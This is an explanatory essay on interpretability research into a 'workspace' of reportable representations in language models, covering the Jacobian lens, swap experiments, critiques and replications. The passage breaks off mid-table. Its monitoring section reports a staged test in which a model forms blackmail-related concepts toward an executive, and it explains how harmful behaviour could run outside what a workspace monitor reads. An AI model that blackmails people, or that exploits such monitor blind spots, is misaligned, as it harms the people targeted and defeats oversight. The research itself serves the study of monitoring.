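# What determines which features enter a language model's workspace

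## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. For every word it processes, the model works out many things, including the grammar of the sentence, the language, the topic and the length of the line. It can put only some of these into words when a user asks. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented evidence that what the model can put into words belongs to a small shared set of representations, a workspace, which the model can report, hold on request and pass to many different computations. They did not explain how a representation enters the workspace.

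Line wrapping is an example of this gap. To continue an old e-mail or a court ruling with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line so that it can break the line at the right column. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeps this count. When they replaced the count with a different one, the model's line breaking changed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, then looked for the count in the workspace of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found almost no trace of it while the model simply continued the text. Number words appeared in the workspace only when they prompted the model for the count or for something that depended on it. Because the two papers studied different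 models, we can only say that Sonnet's circuit is probably similar to Haiku's. But Sonnet also wraps its lines at about the right column, so it must represent the count in some form, whether or not the count is in the workspace.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position in the sequence, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The layers run in a fixed order, and each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so earlier results remain unless a later layer cancels them. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

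A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, one layer does this:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = \tilde{x}_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_t)$$

(Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, which the formulas here omit.) The heads take input from the residual streams at all positions up to $t$, whereas the MLP takes input only from position $t$. Information therefore moves up through the layers at each position, and only attention can move it from earlier positions to later ones. An instruction at the top of a prompt can change what the network computes forty words later only if attention heads carry it there, either directly or through intermediate positions.

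### Features and superposition

On the usual working hypothesis the residual stream is a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for one property or concept, and the length of the vector along that direction gives the strength of the property:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \ \text{most } a_i = 0$$

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent the length of the current line. One is active when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters, another when it has roughly 45 to 65, and the features for longer lines have wider ranges. Because the ranges overlap, two neighbouring features are active together for most line lengths, and their relative strengths indicate the number of characters.

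A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Models use this to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other. If all the directions have length 1, a component that measures the vector along $f_j$ gets $a_j$ plus a small contribution $a_i (f_i \cdot f_j)$ from every other active feature. The error stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A dictionary for a single layer can have a million entries.

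Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that the workspace directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Because of this superposition, the workspace is not a separate compartment. The same information can lie along workspace directions and along other directions at the same position and layer. For information to enter the workspace, some component has to write it again along a workspace direction, but the information doesn't have to move to a different place.

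Most features are not in the workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues sorted a dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction matched a few nameable words. After they excluded features that only promote the next token, the share that qualified peaked at about 15% across layers. The rest mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. The researchers warn that autoencoder features divide the model's representations imperfectly and may combine workspace directions with others, so the 15% is a rough figure.

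### What an attention head and an MLP can do

An attention head copies information from some positions to others. At position $t$ it computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, and for every position $s$ up to $t$ a key $k_s = W_K x_s$. The match between query and key decides how much the head reads from $s$:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

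Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query, and the fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If two positions have scaled scores of 4 and 0, their weights are about 98% and 2%. Giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others, and a head reads almost entirely from a position whose score is well above the rest.

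In this formula, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The matrix $W_{OV}$ forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and in which direction it writes the copy. The QK circuit can also perform computations. When Haiku wraps lines, for example, certain heads rotate the representation of the current character count so that it aligns, at a fixed offset, with the representation of the line width. The score is then large only when the space left on the line falls in a particular range. Together, several such heads with different offsets estimate the remaining space fairly precisely.

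The MLP does the non-linear computing within a position. Many current models use a gated form:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\left[\,\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\, x)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and each entry is one neuron. A common choice for $\phi$ is $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to 0 when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is strongly positive. If a neuron's input row gives 2 and its gate row gives 5, the product is $2\phi(5) \approx 9.9$. If the gate row gives −5 instead, the product is $2\phi(-5) \approx -0.07$. The context can therefore switch the signal on or off through the gate row while the input row's value stays at 2.

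A hypothetical neuron shows how gating could control what enters the workspace. Its input row detects the feature "about 46 characters so far", its gate row detects "the user asks for a count", and its output column points along the workspace direction for the number 46. It would let the count into the workspace exactly when the task calls for it. Nobody has reported finding such a neuron, and it is an assumption that Claude's neurons have gates at all, because the workspace paper describes only their input and output weights. Gating and attention are also not sharply distinct, since a gate in the general sense is any component that multiplies a signal by a factor that depends on context, and the attention weight $A_{ts}$ is such a factor.

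### Global workspace theory

The word "workspace" comes from neuroscience. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that are fast, automatic and largely isolated from each other. In his account, conscious access exists to overcome this isolation by selecting one piece of information at a time and broadcasting it to all the processors, so that any of them can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplifies and sustains the selected content. The broadcast also reaches the processors for speech, so a person can report what is in the workspace but nothing outside it.

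The workspace has a small capacity, so contents compete for entry, and attention biases which ones get in. As evidence, Dehaene and Naccache cite findings that people absorbed in one task fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, and that a second stimulus can reach awareness hundreds of milliseconds late if it arrives while the first still occupies the workspace. In their account, a content enters by ignition, a sudden all-or-none amplification that feedback loops sustain. A stimulus below the threshold produces only brief local activity.

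The theory can suggest how features enter the workspace, but a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers, and its designers build no separate processors into it, so we can't assume the theory's mechanisms carry over unchanged. The functional idea of access, meaning availability for report, reasoning and control, does carry over. The question of which features enter the workspace does not depend on whether this kind of access comes with subjective experience.

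### What the July 2026 paper claimed and what it left open

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues started from reportability. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, scores each vocabulary token by how strongly an activation disposes the model, on average across many contexts, to say that token now or later. For each token and layer, it gives a direction in the residual stream called the token's J-lens vector. Only a few of these vectors are strongly active at a time, and the researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding a small number of them with non-negative weights.

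The researchers searched only for representations of what the model can say, but they claim that these same representations do much more. When instructed, a model can hold a concept in the J-space while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-space also carries unspoken steps of reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has an active vector for "spider" in its middle layers, and when the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the answer changed from 8 to 6. One vector can serve many operations, so replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changes the capital, the language and the continent that the model gives. Fluent writing and much simple recall continue when the J-space is suppressed. The researchers also report that the J-space plays this role only in a middle band of layers, holds a limited amount at once, and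 has unusually strong connections to the components that read from and write to the residual stream.

They treat the J-space as an incomplete approximation of the model's workspace, because the lens has vectors only for concepts with single-token names. They also don't claim that the model has the whole architecture described by the neuroscientific theory, and they say it is unclear whether the competition they observed resembles ignition.

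They list "Mechanistic account of how the J-space is populated" among their limitations and write, "We have not characterized what causes a representation to enter it." Their results show that the same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on what the prompt asks for. They take this as a hint of something like attentional selection, but they have not identified the mechanism. Later work can use the lens without answering this question. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe what a given direction disposes a model to say, which doesn't require explaining how the content entered the J-space.

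"Attentional selection" is a term from psychology, not a finding about attention heads. In some of the experiments, the researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. The name of a property of the text, such as "adjective", entered the J-space at the passage's tokens only when the question asked for it. Since the passage was identical, the difference had to come from the question, and only attention heads can carry information from the question's tokens to the passage's. Attention must therefore play some part. It may play a large one, with heads picking out the content and copying it into the workspace, or a small one, with heads only delivering the instruction to a later position, where an MLP does the rest of the selection.

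A related question on the authors' list is how to predict which computations use the J-space. They suggest that flexible computations use it, where the model must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context specifies, and that routine ones do not. They say they cannot yet tell in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use it. Even a reliable rule of this kind would not explain the mechanism. "Flexible" and "routine" describe tasks, and a layer has access to a description of the task only through features in the residual stream, so some feature has to carry the difference and some component has to act on it.

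### Computing, writing, keeping and using

For a model to report a piece of content or reason with it, three things must happen. First, some component computes the content. Second, the same component or another writes it in workspace form, which in practice means along the J-lens vector of a word for it. Third, later layers and positions keep the content and use it. Strictly speaking, entry is the passage from the first step to the second.

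The character count is the clearest case of content that a model computes but does not write to the J-space. Another experiment in the July paper shows that writing is a separate step. The researchers split the representation of an unspoken intermediate (the spider, in the example above) into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped only the remainder for that of another concept. The answer changed to match the new concept in 28% of trials. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, the rate fell to 6%. So most of the small effect came from later layers taking content from outside the J-space and writing it in.

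A feature written to the J-space is not always used. When the model reads a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appears in the J-space whether the task is to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changes the answer to the first task, but the continuation is still in fluent Spanish.

When a model cannot name a property of a text, its output doesn't show whether it never computed the property, computed it without writing it, or wrote it where no later component read it. Computing and writing can also happen in a single step. The layer that works out that the animal is a spider may write its result directly along the "spider" vector, so that the content never exists outside the workspace. How often this happens is unknown. It affects how much there is to explain, because a selection mechanism can only act on content that exists outside the workspace first.

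### Why the answer matters for monitoring

The J-lens takes little compute to run, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, presents it as a way to detect what a model computes but does not output. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given e-mails that provide the means to blackmail an executive. Words such as "leverage", "threat" and "fake" appear in its J-space before it has written anything. A monitor that reads the workspace can flag such a transcript, but it will miss whatever does not enter the workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs as a fixed circuit, as line wrapping does, and no longer appears in the J-space.

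They also report a small case in which the J-lens may have missed a representation. A user wrote in English about drinking alone at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. A tool that needs more compute, and translates activations into free text, indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. An automated auditor using the J-lens found no Russian-related words at those early positions and concluded that the model had no such representation. The auditor read only one layer, and the free-text tool can confabulate, so it is unclear which was wrong.

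How a monitor should handle such gaps depends on what determines which features enter the workspace. If it is the demands of the task, adding a question might bring the hidden content into the workspace, as asking for the character count does. If training has fixed a computation so that no prompt can route it through the workspace, questions will not help, and the monitor needs a tool that reads the rest of the residual stream.

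## How researchers tell whether a concept is in the workspace

Nearly all the evidence about whether a word entered the workspace or stayed out comes from one instrument, the J-lens. Some errors in J-lens readings look just like the model selecting which words enter.

### Building the J-lens

Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer residual stream at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For a small $\delta$ the shift is close to linear:

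$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta, \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix on the right is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. In a question about capitals, for instance, the concept of France raises the score of "Paris", and in a question about languages it raises "French". To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobian over source positions, over the same and later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

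$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The last step uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token. Row $w$ of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector $v_w$ for token $w$ at layer $\ell$. To apply the lens to an activation, the researchers skip all the remaining layers and put $J_\ell$ in their place:

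$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they take the Jacobian up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

The averaging affects which directions the lens picks up. Suppose one direction raises a word's score by 2 in every prompt, and another raises it by 10 in half the prompts and lowers it by 10 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, although the second direction has the larger effect in every prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves more generally that the lens favours directions whose effect is both large and consistent across contexts and later positions. The lens can therefore barely detect some representations that the model uses heavily but differently in each context.

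### Three readings that can disagree

Researchers most often read the lens by ranking words. Each word's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, divided by a normalising factor. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula in which that factor is the same for every word at a given position. The factor therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes raw scores from two positions not directly comparable. A word counts as present if it ranks high enough, and the cut-off varies. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues required first place when they told the model to hold a concept in mind, the top 3 for the character count, the top 10 for the names of text properties, and the top 25 for words in a list.

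Researchers also measure loading, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and one word's J-lens vector. This shows how strong a single concept is without comparing it to other words.

To get an inventory of the active concepts, they use sparse decomposition, which rebuilds the activation from a few J-lens vectors:

$$h \approx \sum_w c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_w \text{ above } 0$$

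Researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less. An algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the vectors step by step to reduce the remaining error. Without the limit on $k$, many different combinations would rebuild the same activation, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions.

A two-dimensional example shows how the readings can differ. Let two words have the J-lens vectors $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$, both of length 1, and let the activation be $h=(2,0)$.

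| Word | Score $v \cdot h$ | Loading | Coefficient in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The activation is exactly $2v_1$, so the decomposition doesn't include the second word. That word still scores 1.2, but only because its vector overlaps with $v_1$. If the words were "spider" and "insect", a ranked list would show both, while the decomposition would show only "spider".

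The decomposition can also be wrong. If there were a third word with the vector $v_3=(0.6,-0.8)$, and the model had written the second and third words at a strength of 1.67 each, the sum would again be $(2,0)$, and the sparsest decomposition would still contain only the first word. Loading has a different weakness, because it depends on everything else in the activation. If the activation also had a third coordinate of 10, at right angles to all the word vectors, the loading of the first word would drop from 1 to 0.20, while its rank and coefficient would stay the same.

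Agreement between readings is stronger evidence than any single reading. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, for example, reads every direction by both ranking and sparse decomposition.

### Swaps and clamps

None of these readings shows that the model uses what they pick up. To test that, the researchers swap two concepts. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, work out how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

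$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting coefficients, and $\sigma$ swaps the two coefficients. In the example above, $c=(2,0)$ becomes $(0,2)$, and the activation moves from $(2,0)$ to $(1.2,1.6)$, which is $2v_2$. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors does not change.

Deleting a concept is less precise, because it can also weaken another concept. For example, $h=(2,0)$ contains "spider" but not "insect". If a researcher projects "insect" out of $h$ anyway, the result is $(1.28,-0.96)$, and the score of "spider" falls from 2 to 1.28.

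Swaps work best where the loading was already high. The researchers swapped arguments such as "France" and "China" in 192 trials, covering sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed to match the new argument in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words, which had the lowest loading, succeeded in none of 48. The swaps cannot show whether the model calculates with small integers outside the workspace or represents them in the workspace along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for "three" or "four".

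A clamp tests whether an effect passes through the J-space. In the spider experiment described earlier, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their undisturbed values while swapping the rest of its representation, and most of the effect disappeared.

### Evidence that the J-space is privileged

A word's J-lens vector should influence whether the model says that word, because the researchers constructed it that way. They still had to show that other representations of the same concept have less influence. To test this, they obtained concept vectors without the lens by recording the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

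The model then had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the J-space parts of two items' representations, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did this in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also clamped the J-space. Swapping with raw J-lens vectors did so in 88%.

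The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it has about a quarter of the vector's length. The researchers rescaled both parts to the same magnitude before they swapped them, which made the J-space part nearly four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has much more effect at equal magnitude, but not which part has more effect at its natural strength. The small share of variance isn't evidence either way, because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction selected by this kind of averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

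A second test, the injected-thought protocol, distinguishes a concept the model can report from a word it is about to say. The researchers tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and ask what it detects, while adding one J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message. In most trials the model names the injected concept. With "lightning", for example, it did not say the word until the point in its answer where it had to identify the thought. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the raw J-lens vector, but the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

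Pranav Viswanath, who works on interpretability, describes a similar test on the open-weight model Llama-70B in a brief online comment. The model denied every injection outside the J-space, but he found that the injected material still had causal effects. If that holds up, material outside the J-space can influence the model even though the model can't report it.

The best evidence comes from questions whose answer is a different word from the concept being tested, because the lens's construction guarantees much less in those cases. For 90 two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the researchers averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same unspoken intermediate in different words. Swapping the J-space part of this average changed the answer to match the new intermediate in 61% of trials, close to the 60% for raw J-lens vectors. Swapping the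 rest of the average did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% under a clamp.

The researchers tested whether the vector for the intermediate concept, "spider", might contain some of the answer, "eight", by comparing the depths at which swapping each one took effect. Swapping the intermediate worked a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the intermediate has an effect before the answer exists.

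Experiments on other models found a similar but weaker effect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen and transformers that run the same layers several times. At each chosen position, the researchers deleted the ten J-lens directions that best rebuilt the activation. Qwen kept 64% of its previously correct answers, compared with 97% when they deleted ten directions belonging to random tokens. The J-space directions clearly matter more than random ones, but most answers don't depend on them. In the looped models, deleting a single direction seemed misleadingly harmless because the next loop could rebuild it. Deleting ten directions did more damage.

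### Other lenses

The J-lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. Using the logit lens is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption is reasonable in late layers but poor in early ones, and the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, according to earlier work reviewed in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

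The tuned lens uses a separate linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction, so it predicts the answer well but shows the intermediate steps poorly. On a question that led from "color" through "Mars" to "red", the J-lens showed the three words in that order. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave only fragments below about 58% of the model's depth, and the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward.

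Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known unspoken intermediates. The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On two-step questions, deleting a J-lens direction also disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network.

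The researchers also tested a frozen variant of the J-lens, which holds attention patterns fixed when computing the Jacobian. In an ordinary Jacobian, a small change to an activation can alter both which positions later attention heads read from and what they copy. The frozen variant counts only the change in what they copy. It gave similar readings and sometimes stronger causal effects, which suggests that the J-lens vectors mainly reflect content that heads and MLPs pass on, rather than how a direction redirects attention.

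Two further methods cover concepts that have no single-token name. For the template lens, Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and the researchers average the activations at the end of those passages. With $\mu_w$ as this average, $\mu$ as the average over all words and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the activations, the template is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

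where $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the inverse stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which the model is about to say the word from contexts in which it isn't. Under idealised assumptions it approximates what the J-lens measures. On 126 questions whose intermediates ran from one to four tokens, the J-lens got sharply worse as the intermediate grew longer while the template lens held roughly steady. The researchers could also swap the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", which changed the composer's nationality in the answer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few words turn up in its readings almost regardless of context.

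The oracle lens describes activations with whole phrases. It requires training two extra models. The first turns a phrase into a template vector, and the second proposes phrases whose vectors together reconstruct an activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after the same kind of rescaling by covariance. On the blackmail e-mails, the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him", while the J-lens showed only the fragment "black".

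### Measurement faults that look like selection

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, and of its faults this is the easiest to mistake for the model selecting what enters the workspace. "Photosynthesis" has no vector of its own, so it can be fully present in the workspace but appear in the readings only as "phot". A researcher who looked for the whole word would wrongly conclude that the model had kept it out.

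A change of prompt can make a concept seem to enter the workspace when only its format has changed. Suppose the workspace already holds "the next word describes a noun" along a direction with no single-token name, and a question about parts of speech leads the model to write the same content along the vector for "adjective". The J-lens would show the concept entering the workspace, although it was there all along. This error could affect any experiment in which a question seems to bring a property into the workspace. Running the template or oracle lens on both versions of the prompt would help to rule it out.

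There is also evidence that J-lens vectors only approximate the true workspace directions. MLPs in the early workspace layers amplify certain sparse-autoencoder features even more than they amplify J-lens vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that these features are closer to the directions the model uses.

The timing of a concept's entry is also uncertain, because the J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept can therefore seem to enter the workspace at about 38% of the depth only because the lens becomes able to read it there. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may fail to read the early layers because they are so far from the final one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the Jacobian as a local approximation of the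 remaining layers and analyses its bias. However, an experiment with artificially ambiguous words found a change at about the same depth without using the J-lens, so the boundary probably isn't wholly an artefact of the lens. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could report.

A word can drop out of the top 25 even if its own vector has not changed, for example when a new topic raises the scores of thirty other words above its score. On a ranked list, this looks like one concept pushing another out of the workspace. Measuring the old word's loading would show whether it had weakened.

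Finally, the J-lens gives a list of words without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether the model represents eight spiders or one spider with eight legs. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines whether the J-space also encodes which concept fills which role (binding). If roles matter, two prompts could give the same word list while only one makes a concept usable for the task. Researchers could then mistake a difference in binding for a difference in how later layers use the workspace.

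### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026), arguing that the method cannot fail. A theory of consciousness predicts which contents are conscious, and experimenters check the prediction against what the subject reports. If the theory defines conscious contents as the reportable ones, the prediction and the check come from the same source and always match, a problem Hoel calls strict dependency. The J-lens starts from an activation's effect on the output, so in his view it is bound to find that the workspace holds what the model can report. He adds that reasoning and generalisation naturally go along with reportability, which would make the other results unsurprising too.

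Two details in Anthropic's paper support Hoel. The logit lens, which measures even more directly what the model is about to say, captures much of the same structure. The researchers also concede that they drew the line between the workspace and the final output layers in a "somewhat post-hoc" way. Hoel argues that without that line, little separates their workspace from closeness to output.

The charge is partly right. J-lens vectors influence what the model says by construction, which partly explains the result of 59% against 5% for naming an item. But the definition doesn't guarantee that replacing "Spanish" with "French" will change a model's answer to a question about the language of a passage while leaving its fluent Spanish continuation alone, or that a vector chosen because it makes the word "spider" more likely will control whether the answer is 8 or 6. Those experiments could have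 failed, as the swaps of number words did.

Hoel also proposes a simpler reading, in which the J-space is a steady translation of internal processing into output that accumulates across the layers. This fits the late layers well, but it fits less well with how Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, got there only in the final layers. A steady translation into output doesn't explain why 21 and 42 reached the top before the answer did.

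So the objection is strong against treating the J-lens as a test for consciousness, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't attempt, but much weaker against using it to trace intermediate steps. It also means that researchers can't explain what enters the J-space by saying that only reportable content does, because that claim is close to a definition.

### Replications on open models

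Hoel's other argument is empirical. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the geometry of Sonnet 4.5's J-lens vectors across layers, they found distinct early, middle and late blocks. Hoel cites an outside analysis, apparently run with Anthropic's published code, that found no such sharp blocks in a range of open-weight models. He says he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily because it isn't his own, and he notes that the results are early and the replication is not exact. The researchers themselves had noted that the change is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates its sharpness. The limits of 38% and 92% are therefore best treated as figures for Sonnet 4.5, and anyone studying another model has to find its workspace layers separately.

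The functional results have held up better. Anthropic invited outside commentaries on its paper from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the J-space picks out something significant in the model, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analyses.

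*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that an attempt at replication failed on a much smaller and older model. How much this matters depends on the metric, because on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token but better at recovering unspoken intermediates. It is also possible that GPT-2 has no workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know whether small ones have a weaker workspace or none.

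Other researchers can now check this, since *jspace lenses* offers ready-made J-lenses for five open-weight models and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers them for eight. Some of these were made from far fewer prompts than Anthropic used, such as 100 for one of Google's Gemma models. This is probably not a serious problem, because on Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens averaged over only 10 prompts recovered more intermediates than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

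## When the same information enters the workspace and when it does not

To study what determines entry into the J-space, researchers need cases in which the model always has the same information but that information is only sometimes in the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues created several such cases in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, usually by keeping a text fixed and changing what the model has to do with it. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless another model is named.

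### Using a property without naming it

In the paired-question experiment, the model receives one of two questions and then reads a short passage. One question asks it to predict the next word, which requires sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asks it to name that property. The researchers count the positions in the passage where the property's name is among the top 10 J-lens words.

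One passage leads up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answers "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appears in the J-space anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answers "adjective", and related words appear in the J-space at three positions. In a passage about past events, "past" appears when the model has to say when the events took place, but not when it only has to continue the text.

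Four more passages tested British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared in the J-space at few or no positions when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked to name the property. The next-word predictions fit the property every time. For example, the model continued the British-spelled passage with "colour", so it must have represented the spelling even when no word for it was in the J-space.

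These are six worked examples, not a measured rate, and they allow two other explanations. The naming question contains words such as "part of speech", which might raise the scores of all the labels in that family. The researchers counted only the correct label, and counting "noun" and "verb" would show whether the wrong ones rose too. The model is also about to say the label, so it might be preparing its answer early, which would tell us little about how it selects information for wider use.

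### Counting characters

The character-count experiment rules out the explanation that the count enters the workspace only because the model is preparing to say it, since in one of the three tasks the model needs the count but never states it. The experiment used eleven short passages of several lines each. The model had to continue the passage with the same line width, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number.

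In the main example, the count is 46. While the model continues the text, no number words appear in the J-space. When it has to state the count, numbers are among the top three J-lens words at twenty positions. When it has to give the number's first letter, "F", they are among the top three at even more positions, although the model never outputs a number. The same pattern held across the eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

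The researchers then swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The stated count changed from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would give 66) and the first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line break did not move.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence that the line-breaking circuit does not read from the J-space, because the J-space contained almost no numbers to swap during line wrapping. The swap would have done little even if the circuit did read from those directions. A better test would be to add a wrong count to the J-space while the model wraps lines and see whether the break moves.

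### Present in the workspace but unused

The passage-language experiment used eight prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name was among the top three J-lens words at similar rates in all four tasks.

The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. This changed the language the model named and the answers that depended on it. The famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. The model still continued the text in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar for all eight passages.

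| Information | Task | In the J-space? | Does the swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | Wrap the lines | Almost never | No |
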